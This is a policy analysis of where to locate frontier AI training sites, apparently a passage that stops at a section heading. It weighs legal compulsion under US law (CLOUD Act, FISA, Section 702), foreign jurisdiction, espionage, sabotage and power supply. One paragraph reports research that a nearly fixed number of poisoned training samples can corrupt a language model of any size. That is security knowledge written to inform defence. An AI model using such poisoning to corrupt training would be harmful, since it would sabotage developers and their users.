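# Choosing a country for frontier AI training: legal compulsion, intelligence access and power supply

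## What is at stake in the choice of country

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time and the work of training them. Training turns very large amounts of text, images and code into a working model. It takes weeks or months and, at the largest sites, hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Companies that develop these models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have to build or rent data centres for training, and so far they have usually done so in the United States. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) estimates that about three-quarters of the world's advanced AI computing clusters were in the United States in 2025, and 14 percent were in China.

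Building more data centres for AI training in the United States is getting harder because grids lack spare capacity and legislators in several states have proposed bills to block new data centres. Other governments, including those of the Gulf states, offer energy and capital. A developer that accepts may get electricity sooner, but it also puts its most valuable property within reach of the host government's courts, police and intelligence services, usually while remaining within reach of its own government's.

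Brookings' *The national security implications of building frontier AI data centers overseas* (2026), a scoping paper that the Washington think tank published in August, asks which assets and workloads (kinds of computing job) can go to which jurisdictions, and under what conditions. It does not ask whether frontier sites belong abroad at all, because companies already build AI infrastructure overseas. Brookings plans to answer in a series of papers over nine months. Google.org, Google's philanthropic arm, funds the project. Google holds roughly a quarter of the world's AI computing power and so has a commercial stake in the answer, though Brookings states that its publications represent only their authors' views. The paper is also written from the American government's perspective. It treats the legal powers of foreign governments as a risk but does not discuss what the American government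 can itself compel, although a developer has to consider both.

### Why training can move more freely than serving

Training a model and running it to answer users (inference) have different location requirements. Nobody waits for a reply while a model trains, so Agora Energiewende, a German energy think tank, considers latency (the delay while data travels) largely irrelevant to training. The European technology-policy think tank interface concludes that training-heavy clusters can in principle go wherever renewable power is available and affordable, while inference-heavy clusters must be closer to users.

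The claim about inference is weaker than it sounds because, as Agora Energiewende also points out, most of the wait for an AI answer is computation, and the journey to the data centre and back adds little. Phillips-Robins and colleagues agree that latency hardly matters in most AI use today, though they expect self-driving cars, industrial robots and live translation to change that. The law more often ties inference to a place, since many countries have privacy and data-sovereignty rules that require some workloads to run at home. Such rules may cover a hospital's queries but probably not a training run that contains no patient records.

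Copyright law may make training difficult in some jurisdictions, and few countries have the chips for it. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* reports that, in a count of public cloud regions, only 33 countries had AI chips, and 24 of those had chips suited to training. Far fewer could support training at frontier scale. A frontier training site also runs inference, which Brookings counts as part of developing a model when it is done for research, since researchers constantly run unfinished models to test them. A developer using a foreign site for this work can keep its customers' traffic elsewhere but would find it very hard to keep the model itself off the site.

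### What a training site holds

Model weights are the numbers that training produces, and they encode what the model can do. RAND (2024), a study of how to protect weights, describes them as the product of all the expensive inputs to a model, which are computing power, data and improved methods. The study cites training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, both now several generations old. A thief avoids those costs and needs only enough chips to run the model and knowledge of its architecture, the structure into which the numbers fit, which he may be able to infer from the weights. He can then use the model without the developer's restrictions or monitoring. A government that obtained a copy by lawful order would be technically able to do the same, and the developer would have no technical means of recalling the copy.

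A well-chosen and well-guarded location protects model weights better than anything else at the site, because the weights fill terabytes. *Accelerating AI Data Center Security*, from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), notes that nobody can memorise them or pass them on in conversation, and that it is hard to move such a large file out of a building unnoticed.

Stolen weights give a thief one model, ready to run, whereas stolen training methods can be used to build model after model. To use the methods, the thief needs chips, data and engineers, or a buyer who has them. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a later RAND study, reports that between 2012 and 2023 better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of language-model performance about every eight months. The study's example of such a method is reinforcement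 learning from human feedback, which uses people's judgements of a model's answers to improve its behaviour. An adversary who had learned this technique before it was published would have gained no usable model, but would have improved every language model it trained afterwards.

A developer's methods are contained in its code, documents and messages and in its researchers' memories, and a researcher can reveal some of them in a short conversation. The data centre's location therefore determines only part of their security. A developer with its laboratory in San Francisco and its chips in Norway still keeps most of what it knows in San Francisco, although the code for the training run has to be in Norway too.

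Much training data comes from public web pages or commercial suppliers, so a stolen copy is worth less to a rival than the other assets. Private collections, licensed material and anything that identifies people are exceptions, and New America lists the loss of sensitive training data among the results of a successful cyberattack on an AI data centre. Altering training data may do more harm than stealing it. According to Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations*, researchers found that the number of poisoned samples needed to corrupt a language model stays nearly constant as the training set grows. An intruder who inserts a modest number of files may therefore do as much damage to a huge model as to a small one.

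User logs record what people asked and what the model answered. A training site holds them only if the developer trains on customers' conversations or uses idle chips to serve the public. Losing them helps a rival laboratory little but greatly harms users, who may have typed in medical histories or business plans. Logs are also what police or litigants are most likely to demand in an ordinary inquiry or lawsuit, so it is worth keeping them off the site, which is one of the easier precautions a developer can take.

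The chips are also at stake. Phillips-Robins and colleagues cite Bank of America research that puts IT equipment, mainly chips, at about 80 percent of a data centre's capital cost. They estimate that a 100-megawatt site, which is large but below frontier-training scale, brings in nearly $200 million a month at full capacity, so even a temporary shutdown is expensive. Chips can also be stolen. Brookings observes that Nvidia's standalone H100 and H200 processors are portable enough to smuggle, whereas the Cerebras WSE-3 is much harder to steal. A developer with money and time can replace lost chips but cannot undo the copying of a weight file.

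### The parties, and the governments behind them

Amazon runs a very large cluster for Anthropic at New Carlisle, Indiana. Anthropic is the developer and Amazon is the operator, the company that runs the data centre or its cloud service. Both companies are American and the site is in the United States, which keeps the legal position fairly simple. It can quickly become complicated when the data centre is abroad. The developer's home state is the country whose law governs it as a company, and the host state is the country where the data centre stands. The operator may come from a third country and the landowner from a fourth.

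The landowner matters because it may rent space in the same building to several companies, which share the power, cooling and network connections. *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* (Shah and Feldman, 2026) reports that this arrangement, called colocation, covers more than 90 percent of public data centres and about a fifth of global computing capacity, and that landlords rarely publicise who their other tenants are. The chip supplier matters even if it never visits the site, because its government can require a licence to export chips, and a site that cannot get replacements quickly becomes outdated.

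Each of these companies can give some government a reason to claim authority, and international law recognises two relevant principles. Under the territorial principle, a state may regulate what happens on its soil or has substantial effects there. Under the nationality principle, it may regulate its own citizens and companies wherever they act. In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2026) call the legal basis for such a claim a jurisdictional hook. They argue that operators supply a strong one, because the United States and China both have laws that oblige their companies to produce data wherever it is stored. American companies run about half of the foreign data-centre projects in the paper's dataset, measured by investment.

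The essay *Sovereign Compute* gives an example from June 2025, when Microsoft's French subsidiary told a French Senate hearing under oath that it could not guarantee data sovereignty against the American authorities, even for data stored in France. The United States had jurisdiction over the company even though the data was on French territory.

A developer that moves a site from its home state to a foreign one becomes subject to another government, because the foreign state has jurisdiction over the site and the home state keeps jurisdiction over the company. If an American developer rents from an American operator in France, for example, France has jurisdiction over the site and the United States has jurisdiction over both companies. Moving a site out of a country frees a developer from that country's jurisdiction only if the developer is foreign to that country and its operator and suppliers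 are not subject to that jurisdiction either.

A government's legal claim does not guarantee it control. Richardson and colleagues stress that the outcome depends on the government's power to enforce the claim, whether the company cooperates, and agreements between states. A judge can order a company to hand over weights held in another country, but if that country's law forbids it and only local staff hold the keys, the order may lead to a long dispute between the two governments without producing the weights.

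### Five exposures

Governments can act on a training site through legal orders, covert action or force. Choosing a different country seldom lowers all three risks at once.

Compelled disclosure is a legal order to hand over data, records or a model. A French developer that trains at home on a French operator's machines and does no business in America is less exposed to such orders from American courts. A prosecutor in New York has no obvious company to serve, whereas she could serve Amazon if it ran the machines. But American intelligence agencies do much of their work abroad, where they are less restricted, and they can try to obtain the developer's weights without serving an order on the company.

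Compelled assistance goes further, because the company must help an agency gain access, for example by changing a system, and often may not tell anyone. A developer could move to a country without such a law. If that country has no chip industry and a foreign government licenses every shipment, the developer would avoid secret orders, but a public order could stop its hardware deliveries. The Help Net Security article notes that suppliers can cut off countries that cannot make their own chips.

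A host state can order a training run halted, cut its power, block an export or seize the machines. In the United Arab Emirates, Phillips-Robins and colleagues report, officials can direct state-owned utilities to prioritize AI infrastructure, which helps sites open quickly. Presumably, they can also put a site last. Brookings warns of a slower form of pressure, in which a developer has sunk billions into a country and leaving is so costly that the host gains leverage in unrelated disputes. Splitting the work between two host states weakens these threats, but it can leave copies of the weights under two legal systems, each with its own power to demand disclosure.

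Covert collection means spying by hacking, tapping cables or recruiting staff, without serving an order on the company. An intruder who can read a system can often alter it too, so covert access also creates a risk of sabotage. Shah and Feldman argue that tampering is much easier overseas, where short-term local contractors swap servers and American oversight is weaker, and IAPS likewise expects sites outside the West to be especially vulnerable. Both arguments are plausible, but Shah and Feldman cite no actual theft of weights from a shared building, and their concern applies less to a campus with a single tenant. Sites at home are vulnerable too. TIME's *Every AI Datacenter Is Vulnerable to Chinese Espionage, Report Says* describes a 2025 report that found neither existing data centres nor the laboratories secure enough to stop a capable state from stealing weights. An Asian developer might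 still be better protected from Chinese spies on a guarded American campus than in a rented hall in Kuala Lumpur, but using the American site would give the United States a territorial claim over its model.

An attacker can take a large cluster offline without access to its computers by damaging cooling, transformers or generators. Iranian drones damaged Amazon facilities in the Gulf in March 2026, and the Modern War Institute at West Point expects the largest AI campuses to become high-value targets. A host government can promise a great deal in a negotiated agreement, but Brookings points out that it cannot promise the building will survive a war. A developer that chose Germany over the Gulf for this reason would have its chips far from Iranian drones, but it would be subject to European data-protection authorities, which can demand information and order a company to stop processing personal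 data.

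## How to find out which governments can give orders

Each company involved in a training site can expose it to orders from another government, so a developer can find out which governments have this power by listing the companies and investigating each one. It can do most of this before signing anything, using company registers, draft contracts and direct questions to the operator.

### Listing the companies and their governments

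The list should cover everyone who owns, runs or uses part of the site, including the developer, the operator, the landowner and the owner of the chips, which may be a separate company. For example, the British cloud company Nscale is building an AI campus at Narvik in northern Norway. Telecompaper's *Nscale sets up Narvik data centre management JV* reports that Nscale has formed a joint venture with Nordkraft, a regional energy group, to manage the facilities. The venture belongs on the list even if it has no passwords, because its staff presumably have physical access to the machines.

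For each company, the developer records the place of incorporation, the parent company, the key staff, the holders of encryption keys and the origin of any chips it supplies. Incorporation gives a state a claim to jurisdiction under the nationality principle. A court may also be able to order a parent company to hand over what a foreign subsidiary holds. The CLOUD Act, a 2018 American law, governs access to data that service providers hold. In *Proposition de loi relative à la sécurisation des marchés publics numériques*, a report for the French Senate's law committee, Richard (2025) interprets the Act as covering the foreign subsidiaries of American companies, as well as non-American companies that have American customers. It is therefore worth also recording the countries where each company does business.

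Key staff are the administrators who can log in to the machines and the executives who can instruct those administrators. Their home countries may differ from the company's. While lawyers contest an order in one country, police in another can still question an administrator who lives there.

Whether an order for stored data produces anything readable depends on who holds the encryption keys. France's cybersecurity agency, ANSSI, told Richard that encryption alone does not adequately protect data from foreign laws, partly because customers usually keep their keys in the cloud too. Listing data as "encrypted" is therefore not enough, because the developer also needs to know which company has the keys, in which country, and who can use them.

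The United States belongs on almost every project's list of governments that can give orders, because it can require export licences for American-designed chips. Richardson and colleagues found American-designed processors in every AI project for which they could identify the chips.

Next to each entry, the developer writes the government that gains a basis for giving orders from it. The host state always appears, because the site is on its territory. A government that appears several times can choose which company to approach, and will probably prefer the one least likely to resist or to tell the developer.

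### Which claims a government could enforce

The list so far contains only claims. To judge whether a government could enforce one, the developer can ask whether its officials could take the material themselves. A host state's police can enter the building and remove the disks. A government without that option has to pressure someone who can deliver the material, which requires assets to seize, a business to fine, or staff or executives within its reach. Without any of these, a government can't force the company to comply, though the company may choose to if it hopes to do business there one day.

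European data-protection law shows why the place of enforcement matters. As Richard explains, Article 48 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) makes a foreign court's order to hand over personal data unenforceable in the European Union unless an international agreement supports it. An American prosecutor therefore can't rely on a French court to enforce such an order without an agreement. But if the company's parent is in Seattle, an American judge can fine the parent until it complies, which forces the company to break either American or European law.

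In June 2025, Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's director of public and legal affairs, told a French Senate inquiry that Microsoft could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to foreign authorities without French consent.

*Microsoft admits it 'cannot guarantee' data sovereignty* (Kunert, 2025) gives a fuller account, in which Carniaux immediately said no such transfer had ever happened. He told the senators that Microsoft rejects unfounded requests and asks the American authorities to go to the customer instead. When that is impossible, it responds in "extremely specific and limited cases". He accepted that Microsoft would have to hand over the data if a request was well founded, but said that no European company or public body had been affected since Microsoft began publishing its transparency reports.

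A second inquiry took up the subject again in May 2026. According to the French National Assembly's *Compte rendu n° 44* (2026), Microsoft France's president, Corine de Bilbao, testified that the company had never given a foreign authority data belonging to a French public-sector customer. She said there had been one case in three years involving a private company. That is hard to reconcile with Carniaux's statement unless the company was not European or the case came after his hearing, and she did not say which. Asked repeatedly whether Microsoft would be legally obliged to hand over data once its appeals had failed, she did not answer yes or no and offered to reply in writing.

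Amazon's representative said that the company had given the American government no data belonging to businesses or governments outside the United States. Google's representative said that the company obeys judges wherever it operates, and that American law lets it publish the number of foreign-intelligence requests only as a range, such as 0 to 500. The inquiry's chairman, Philippe Latombe, asked how the other two companies could give exact counts when some requests are secret. He was not persuaded by Amazon's earlier statement that its count included secret requests.

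On this evidence, American orders rarely reach the data of European business customers. That may not reassure a developer of frontier models much, since a low rate of ordinary requests is a poor guide to the risk of an order for model weights.

 

Requests under the CLOUD Act seek evidence of particular crimes, whereas a government that wanted a frontier model would have to ask only once.

### How often the operator is foreign

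Richardson and colleagues tried to measure how much computing outside the United States is run by operators that answer to another government. During 2024 they searched 193 countries and found 775 projects in 123 of them, including planned data centres, supercomputers and computing clouds. They asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, whether each country had any "sovereign compute projects", including partnerships with large companies. Where that produced nothing clear, they searched Google and industry databases. They took no data from Perplexity's own summaries and checked every entry by hand. The wording of the question probably favoured projects with government backing or a famous partner.

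The researchers counted a company as an operator if it ran the data centre or provided its cloud service. They started with a list of well-known providers, checked that each had played that role, and left out companies that had supplied only money or hardware.

Few projects publish their chip counts, so the study uses reported investment, $360 billion in total, as a proxy for computing capacity. This assumes a dollar buys the same amount of computing everywhere, although wages, import costs and bulk discounts differ. The proxy probably works better for AI sites than for ordinary data centres, because chips account for most of an AI site's cost.

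| Operator | Share of projects | Share of value | Share of AI projects | Share of AI value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| From the host country | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
| From another country | 12% | negligible | 1% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

American companies have a much bigger share of the value than of the projects because their projects are larger. The Chinese figures include projects inside China and are probably too low, since China publishes little about its computing infrastructure.

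The largest gap in the data is that 36 percent of the value has no identified operator. The American share could therefore be anywhere from 48 percent, if none of those operators are American, to 84 percent, if all of them are. Among projects with a known operator, it is about 75 percent. The data also end in the third quarter of 2024, so they miss two years of rapid construction, and some of the planned projects may never open.

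Richardson and colleagues combine their result with an estimate that 54 percent of the world's computing capacity is on American soil. Adding 48 percent of the remaining 46 percent gives the United States a possible claim over about 76 percent of global capacity, or 80 percent if the AI share is used. The figures from Phillips-Robins and colleagues for advanced AI clusters give a similar total of about 81 percent, if American companies run 56 percent of the clusters outside the United States and China. The study does not measure how much of this claim the United States could enforce.

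A developer that wants to avoid both American and Chinese operators could look first at India, Taiwan, South Korea and South Africa, where the researchers found more than $10 billion of projects with no identifiable operator from either country. Some of those projects may not have named their operator yet. Avoiding American companies altogether is much harder, because they operated, owned, funded or supplied hardware for projects worth 93 percent of the AI total.

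### An American developer in Norway

Suppose an American developer rents a training cluster from an American cloud company, which built it on land owned by a Norwegian firm. The cloud company employs its site staff through a Norwegian subsidiary. The developer encrypts its stored files and keeps the keys in California.

| Company | Government with a hook | What it might order | How it could enforce the order |
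|---|---|---|---|
| Developer | United States | Hand over weights, code or logs | Fines, assets and executives at home |
| Cloud company | United States | Hand over what it or its subsidiary can obtain | Fines, assets and executives at home |
| Cloud company's subsidiary | Norway | Hand over records, admit police, stop work | Staff and machines in Norway |
| Landowner | Norway | Open the site or close it | Land and staff in Norway |
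| Chip supplier | United States | Withhold further chips | Export licences |

What each government may lawfully order depends on its statutes, but the table already shows differences in what each could obtain or stop. The United States can seek the weights from the developer, which has both the files and the keys, or from the cloud company, which may have only encrypted files but controls the machines that decrypt them during training. Norway can seize the disks but would need the keys from California to read them. It is much better placed to stop the work, since the building and its power supply are on its territory. The landowner can let officials onto the site but does not have the model.

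If a Norwegian company with no office or assets in the United States replaced the American cloud company, the American government would lose its easiest route through the operator, but it could still order the developer to produce the weights. The developer would benefit mainly by knowing about the demand, because an agency could no longer go quietly to an American cloud company and would have to approach the developer or spy. On Richard's reading of the CLOUD Act, the Norwegian operator might remain subject to American claims because the developer is an American customer. Such a claim would be difficult to enforce, because the American government would have nothing to seize except, perhaps, the rent that the developer owes the operator.

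Norway can now compel the operator more easily, because its directors, administrators and bank accounts are all in the country and no foreign parent can tell them to refuse. If the operator also manages the encryption keys, Norway could order it to hand over readable weights. An American developer that changes operator to escape its own government may therefore gain little and become more exposed to Norway. A French developer would gain much more from the same change, because it would remove the American company best able to access its model.

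A British operator would add Britain to the list and might not remove much American power. The Norwegian magazine Teknisk Ukeblad reports that Nscale, a British operator, has a $45 billion contract to supply computing from a campus in West Virginia, and that the customer is Anthropic, according to Bloomberg. A company with that much business in the United States would find it hard to defy an American court over a site in Norway. With a Chinese operator, the developer would have to consider China's national intelligence law, which Richard describes as obliging companies to support the intelligence services. Norway is one of only five countries where Richardson and colleagues found both American and Chinese operators.

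The list can also go out of date before a site opens. OpenAI's *Introducing Stargate Norway* described the Narvik campus as a project that Nscale and the Norwegian company Aker would own equally, with OpenAI as an initial customer. By April 2026, OpenAI's talks had ended without an agreement and Microsoft had agreed to rent the capacity, according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Takes Over Stargate Norway Data Center From OpenAI* (2026). ICT Business' *Microsoft Agrees to Rent Data Center Capacity in Norway* reports that Nscale had also taken over sole management of the project. Aker still had a link to the project through Nscale, as The Next Web (2026) names it as one of two lead investors in Nscale's $2 billion funding round that March.

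Outsiders can follow such changes only roughly. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks large data centres using satellite images and public documents, lists Nscale as the chips' owner and Microsoft as their user, but marks both entries "likely". A developer negotiating a lease can ask for the documents. It can also require notice from the operator before a new owner, manager or key-holder comes in, and reserve the right to remove its model first.

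## What United States law can compel a developer to disclose

In the Norwegian example, the American government could put pressure on both the developer and its cloud company even though their machines were abroad. American statutes determine what it could make them disclose, and American law gives officials no general power to demand a company's files. A prosecutor must be investigating a crime, a litigant must have a lawsuit, and an intelligence agency must be seeking foreign intelligence.

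The table lists the main instruments. FISA is the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978, which created the secret Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court to rule on the government's applications.

| Instrument | Who issues it | May the recipient talk about it? | Where the recipient can object |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grand jury subpoena | Federal prosecutor | Usually | Federal district court |
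| Search warrant for premises | Judge | Usually | Federal district court, after the search |
| Warrant for data held by a service provider | Judge | Not if a judge adds a gag order | Federal district court |
| Civil discovery request | The opposing party's lawyers | Usually, unless a protective order applies | The court hearing the lawsuit |
| National security letter | FBI | Usually not | Federal district court |
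| Individual FISA order | Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court | No | The same court, in secret |
| Section 702 directive | Attorney General and Director of National Intelligence | No | The same court, in secret |

### Subpoenas and search warrants

A federal grand jury, a panel of citizens that decides whether to bring criminal charges, gathers evidence by subpoena. A prosecutor can issue a subpoena without a judge's approval and use it to demand documents, data and other objects. That wording does not exclude model weights or training code. The recipient must produce any requested material in its possession, custody or control, which depends on whether the company can get the material, not where it is stored. If engineers in San Francisco can download the weights from a site in Norway, the developer controls the Norwegian copy.

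Courts applied this rule to foreign records long before cloud computing. In 1983 a federal appeals court upheld a subpoena for records that the Swiss commodities trading company Marc Rich kept in Switzerland, and the company faced a fine of $50,000 for every day it refused. A year later another appeals court upheld fines of about $1.8 million against the Bank of Nova Scotia, a Canadian bank with an office in Miami, for being slow to produce records from the Cayman Islands, where secrecy law restricted their disclosure. Neither company was American, but both had enough connection with the United States for its courts to fine them.

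A company can ask a judge to quash a subpoena that is unreasonable or oppressive. Arguing that the material is irrelevant seldom works, because the Supreme Court held in 1991 that the recipient must show there is no reasonable possibility that it is relevant. A developer would do better to argue that copying the weights is dangerous and that a supervised inspection would serve as well. Most investigations would have little use for the weights. A fraud prosecutor, for example, wants emails and test results. But a case about a stolen or sabotaged model might depend on the weights themselves.

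Moving the servers abroad does more to hinder a physical search. A federal judge can generally authorise searches only within their own district, and FBI agents have no authority to enter a building in Norway. The American government would have to ask Norway for mutual legal assistance, in which one country's authorities gather evidence for another, and Norwegian officials would decide whether to help. The FBI could still search the San Francisco office and take any copies it found there.

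### Civil discovery and the ChatGPT logs

Private litigants can also compel disclosure through civil discovery, which requires each side to hand over relevant material in its possession, custody or control if the request is proportionate to the case. The copyright lawsuit that The New York Times filed against OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 shows how far discovery can reach.

In May 2025 the magistrate judge, Ona Wang, ordered OpenAI to keep all the ChatGPT output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations that users had asked it to delete or that privacy laws might have required it to delete. Its duty to save new conversations ended that September. In November Wang ordered the company to give the plaintiffs 20 million conversations with identifying details removed, and a district judge upheld the order in January 2026. OpenAI had proposed a sample of 20 million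 when the plaintiffs wanted 120 million, but it later argued that it should search the sample and hand over only the relevant conversations.

OpenAI would have had the same duties if it had stored the logs in Norway, because it would still have controlled them. Not keeping the logs would have helped more, but a company can't start deleting evidence once it expects a lawsuit.

Opponents can inspect material in discovery without taking a copy. In a separate case brought by book authors, OpenAI agreed in 2024 to let the plaintiffs' lawyers inspect training data on a secured computer without internet access. A developer facing a request for weights could propose the same arrangement, and a judge can issue a protective order that limits who sees the material and how they may use it.

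A company can cite foreign law to argue against discovery, but that law does not exempt it. In *Aérospatiale* (1987), the Supreme Court held that a French statute against disclosing evidence abroad did not stop American courts from ordering French companies to produce it. The judge weighs how important and specific the request is, where the information originated, whether it is available another way, and both countries' interests. Weighing another country's interests in this way is called comity.

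### From Microsoft Ireland to the CLOUD Act

A separate statute, the Stored Communications Act of 1986, applies when a company holds data for its customers. It forbids service providers from giving the contents of customers' communications to private litigants, who have to ask the customer instead. The government can get basic account details with a subpoena and some other records with a court order. It generally needs a warrant to get contents, and a warrant requires probable cause (good reason to believe that the data contains evidence of a crime).

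In December 2013, federal prosecutors investigating drug trafficking obtained such a warrant for a Microsoft email account. Microsoft handed over the account records it kept in the United States but refused to produce the emails, which were on a server in Dublin, arguing that a warrant has no force in Ireland. The government replied that Microsoft could retrieve the emails from its American offices, so the warrant was more like a subpoena to a company than a search of a foreign building.

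Two judges in New York agreed with the government. An appeals court reversed them in 2016, holding that Congress had not written the 1986 Act to apply abroad. The Supreme Court heard the case in February 2018, but Congress passed the CLOUD Act the following month, before the justices ruled. Prosecutors obtained a new warrant under the amended law, and the Court dismissed the case as moot.

The new provision, section 2713 of title 18 of the United States Code, requires a provider of an "electronic communication service" or a "remote computing service" to meet its existing duties under the 1986 Act wherever the data is. Those duties are to preserve, back up or disclose the contents of communications, and records or other information "pertaining to a customer or subscriber", that are in the provider's possession, custody or control. Section 2713 creates no new kind of demand, and the government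 still needs whatever warrant or order the 1986 Act requires.

### Weights on the developer's own machines

The CLOUD Act covers communications from a provider's customers and records about those customers. When an American laboratory runs its own machines, its model weights are neither, because the laboratory is not its own customer. The text therefore does not support the common claim that the Act lets the American government take such a laboratory's models from anywhere in the world.

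The Act does apply to users' conversations if the developer's chatbot counts as one of the two kinds of service it covers, which seems likely. In October 2025 Forbes reported what it called the first known federal warrant for OpenAI's data about a ChatGPT user. Models that customers have adjusted with their own data and keep on the developer's servers are a harder case, because a customer has a better claim that such a model belongs to its account.

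The error makes little practical difference to an American developer, since a prosecutor with a well-founded case could demand the weights with an ordinary subpoena. It matters more to a French developer that owns its machines in France and does no business in the United States, because the CLOUD Act gives American prosecutors no power over its weights and an ordinary subpoena would be hard to enforce.

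### Weights stored with a cloud company

The claim is much stronger when the developer rents its machines, because the developer is then itself a customer. American law defines an electronic communication as almost any transfer of data by wire or radio, so a weight file that the developer uploads to cloud storage probably qualifies. The 1986 Act also covers contents "created by means of computer processing" of material that the customer sent. If the rented chips produced the weights, this describes training fairly well, since the developer sends data and code and the machines turn them into weights. No published decision appears to have tested this reading.

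A data center operator could resist a demand for model weights under the Stored Communications Act on two grounds. The Act defines a remote computing service as one offered "to the public", and a campus that a company builds for a single developer may not qualify. A landlord that supplies only power, cooling and locked rooms may also not control the weights. Winning on either ground would not necessarily protect the weights, because the government could try to obtain them from the operator with an ordinary subpoena or seek them from the developer.

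The Act doesn't require a provider to be able to decrypt its customers' data, so an operator without the keys could supply readable weights only during training.

The developer might not learn of a warrant served on its operator, because a judge can forbid the operator to tell its customer. Justice Department guidance from 2017 advises prosecutors to approach a business customer directly unless that would harm the investigation. This is consistent with Carniaux's account of Microsoft asking the authorities to go to the customer. However, the guidance doesn't bind a prosecutor who suspects the developer itself. A contract can at least require the operator to notify the developer whenever the law allows, and to challenge any gag order.

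### Challenges based on foreign law, and agreements between states

The CLOUD Act gives providers a special way to object when an order conflicts with foreign law. Within 14 days, a provider may ask the court to cancel or change the order if it reasonably believes that the customer is neither an American nor resident in the United States, and that disclosure would create a material risk of breaking the law of a "qualifying foreign government". The court then weighs the interests of both countries, the customer's connection with each and the other ways of getting the evidence.

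A government qualifies only if it has an agreement with the United States under the Act and gives providers a similar right to object. Britain's agreement came into force in October 2022 and Australia's in January 2024. Each agreement also lets the partner's investigators send orders for data directly to providers in the United States, without going through mutual legal assistance. The agreements cover serious crime, and Britain and Australia may not use them to target Americans.

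Few developers could benefit from this challenge. An operator can't bring it if the developer it serves is American. An operator serving a French developer can't bring it either, unless France has an agreement in force with the United States. That operator can still ask for the older comity review the Supreme Court described in *Aérospatiale*, which the CLOUD Act left intact. But judges have often ordered disclosure after such a review.

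Richard's reading that the Act covers even a foreign company with American customers also needs qualifying. Section 2713 does not distinguish by nationality, but an American court must first have jurisdiction over the company. The Justice Department stated in a 2019 white paper that the Act had not extended that jurisdiction. A Norwegian operator could contest jurisdiction if its only link to the United States were one American tenant in Norway, but it would probably lose if it ran a sales office in New York.

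### National security letters

The FBI can demand some records without going to a judge. The *Annual Statistical Transparency Report* (2026) from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which oversees American intelligence agencies, describes national security letters as administrative subpoenas. The FBI may use them only for information relevant to a national security investigation, and they cover subscriber details, records of who communicated with whom, financial records and credit reports. From 2023 to 2025 the FBI issued roughly 9,000 to 11,000 letters a year, containing 29,000 to 37,000 separate requests.

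The FBI can forbid the recipient to mention the letter by certifying that disclosure could cause harm, for example to an investigation. The recipient can challenge both the demand and the gag in a district court. The letters do not cover model weights, code or the content of messages. The FBI could use them to learn who holds an account with a developer, or which accounts its engineers have been in touch with. Moving a training cluster abroad would probably change nothing, because the FBI serves the letter on the company, whose billing and account records normally stay at head office.

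### Individual FISA orders

An agency usually needs an order naming a particular target before it can intercept communications or search premises for foreign intelligence inside the United States. It must convince the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court that there is probable cause to believe the target is a foreign power or its agent and uses the account or place in question. If the FBI suspected an engineer of passing a laboratory's training methods to China, the engineer would be a plausible target, and the court could order the laboratory to help with the surveillance and keep it secret.

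ODNI estimates that these orders and a related set for Americans abroad covered 606 targets in 2025, 49 of them American citizens, residents or organisations. The court sometimes refuses applications. In January 2025 it denied the FBI permission to use a classified surveillance technique because the Bureau had not shown that a foreign power or its agent was using each of the places it wanted to monitor. The physical-search power applies only within the United States, so it does not cover a cluster in Norway.

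FISA once had a provision better suited to obtaining a weight file. After 2001, the government could ask the court for an order to produce "any tangible thing" relevant to certain intelligence investigations. That power expired in March 2020, except for investigations and offences that had already begun. For newer matters, according to ODNI, the government can seek business records only from transport carriers, hotels and similar lodging, physical storage facilities and vehicle-rental companies. These categories do not include AI developers. The court issued only three business-records orders in 2025, all under the exception for older cases.

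### How Section 702 works

Section 702 of FISA, which Congress added in 2008, let the government collect the communications of foreigners abroad from American companies without a court order for each person. Collection worked in four steps, and still does under the arrangements that followed the section's repeal.

The Attorney General and the Director of National Intelligence first sign a certification that describes a category of foreign intelligence to collect and sets rules for choosing targets, handling data about Americans and searching the results. By 2025 the court had approved categories for foreign governments and related entities, terrorism, weapons of mass destruction and the drug trade, but none specifically about AI.

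The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court then reviews the certification and its rules and can approve them for up to a year, but it does not approve the individual targets. In February 2025 it rejected the drug-trade certification because the rules for handling and searching Americans' information were too loose, and in April approved an amended version.

Once the court has approved a certification, the government can issue directives requiring companies to help. Analysts at the National Security Agency (NSA) or the FBI choose targets and identify them by "selectors", such as email addresses and telephone numbers. For each selector, they must record why they believe its user is a foreigner outside the United States who is likely to have, receive or communicate relevant intelligence.

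Finally, the company provides the communications linked to the selectors, and agencies store and search them. ODNI estimates there were 349,823 targets in 2025, up 20 percent from 291,824 in 2024. The number of people may be lower, because the agencies count each selector as a separate target until they learn that two belong to the same person.

A company incorporated in the United States counts as a "U.S. person", so the government may not target an American developer under Section 702, wherever its servers are, but it can still collect the developer's messages to a foreign partner who is a target. Foreign entities can be targets, so a French developer can be one, but the information sought has to fit an approved category. A state-backed laboratory would fit the category for foreign governments more easily than a private start-up would. A 2022 executive order forbids collecting foreign trade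 secrets to give American companies a competitive advantage, though it allows collecting them to protect national security.

It is less clear that a Section 702 directive could compel a company to hand over model weights than messages. A French developer's files on an American cloud service look like stored communications, and the government might treat the account name as a selector. *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (Congressional Research Service, 2026) describes Section 702 as authority for domestic surveillance, so keeping the files on a server in France might help. But Section 702 has no equivalent of section 2713 to settle whether a directive covers foreign files that an American company can retrieve from the United States, and no published ruling appears to settle this either. Switching to a French operator would remove that uncertainty, although the NSA could still try to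 collect the files abroad under Executive Order 12333, which requires no directive to a company.

### The 2024 definition and data centres

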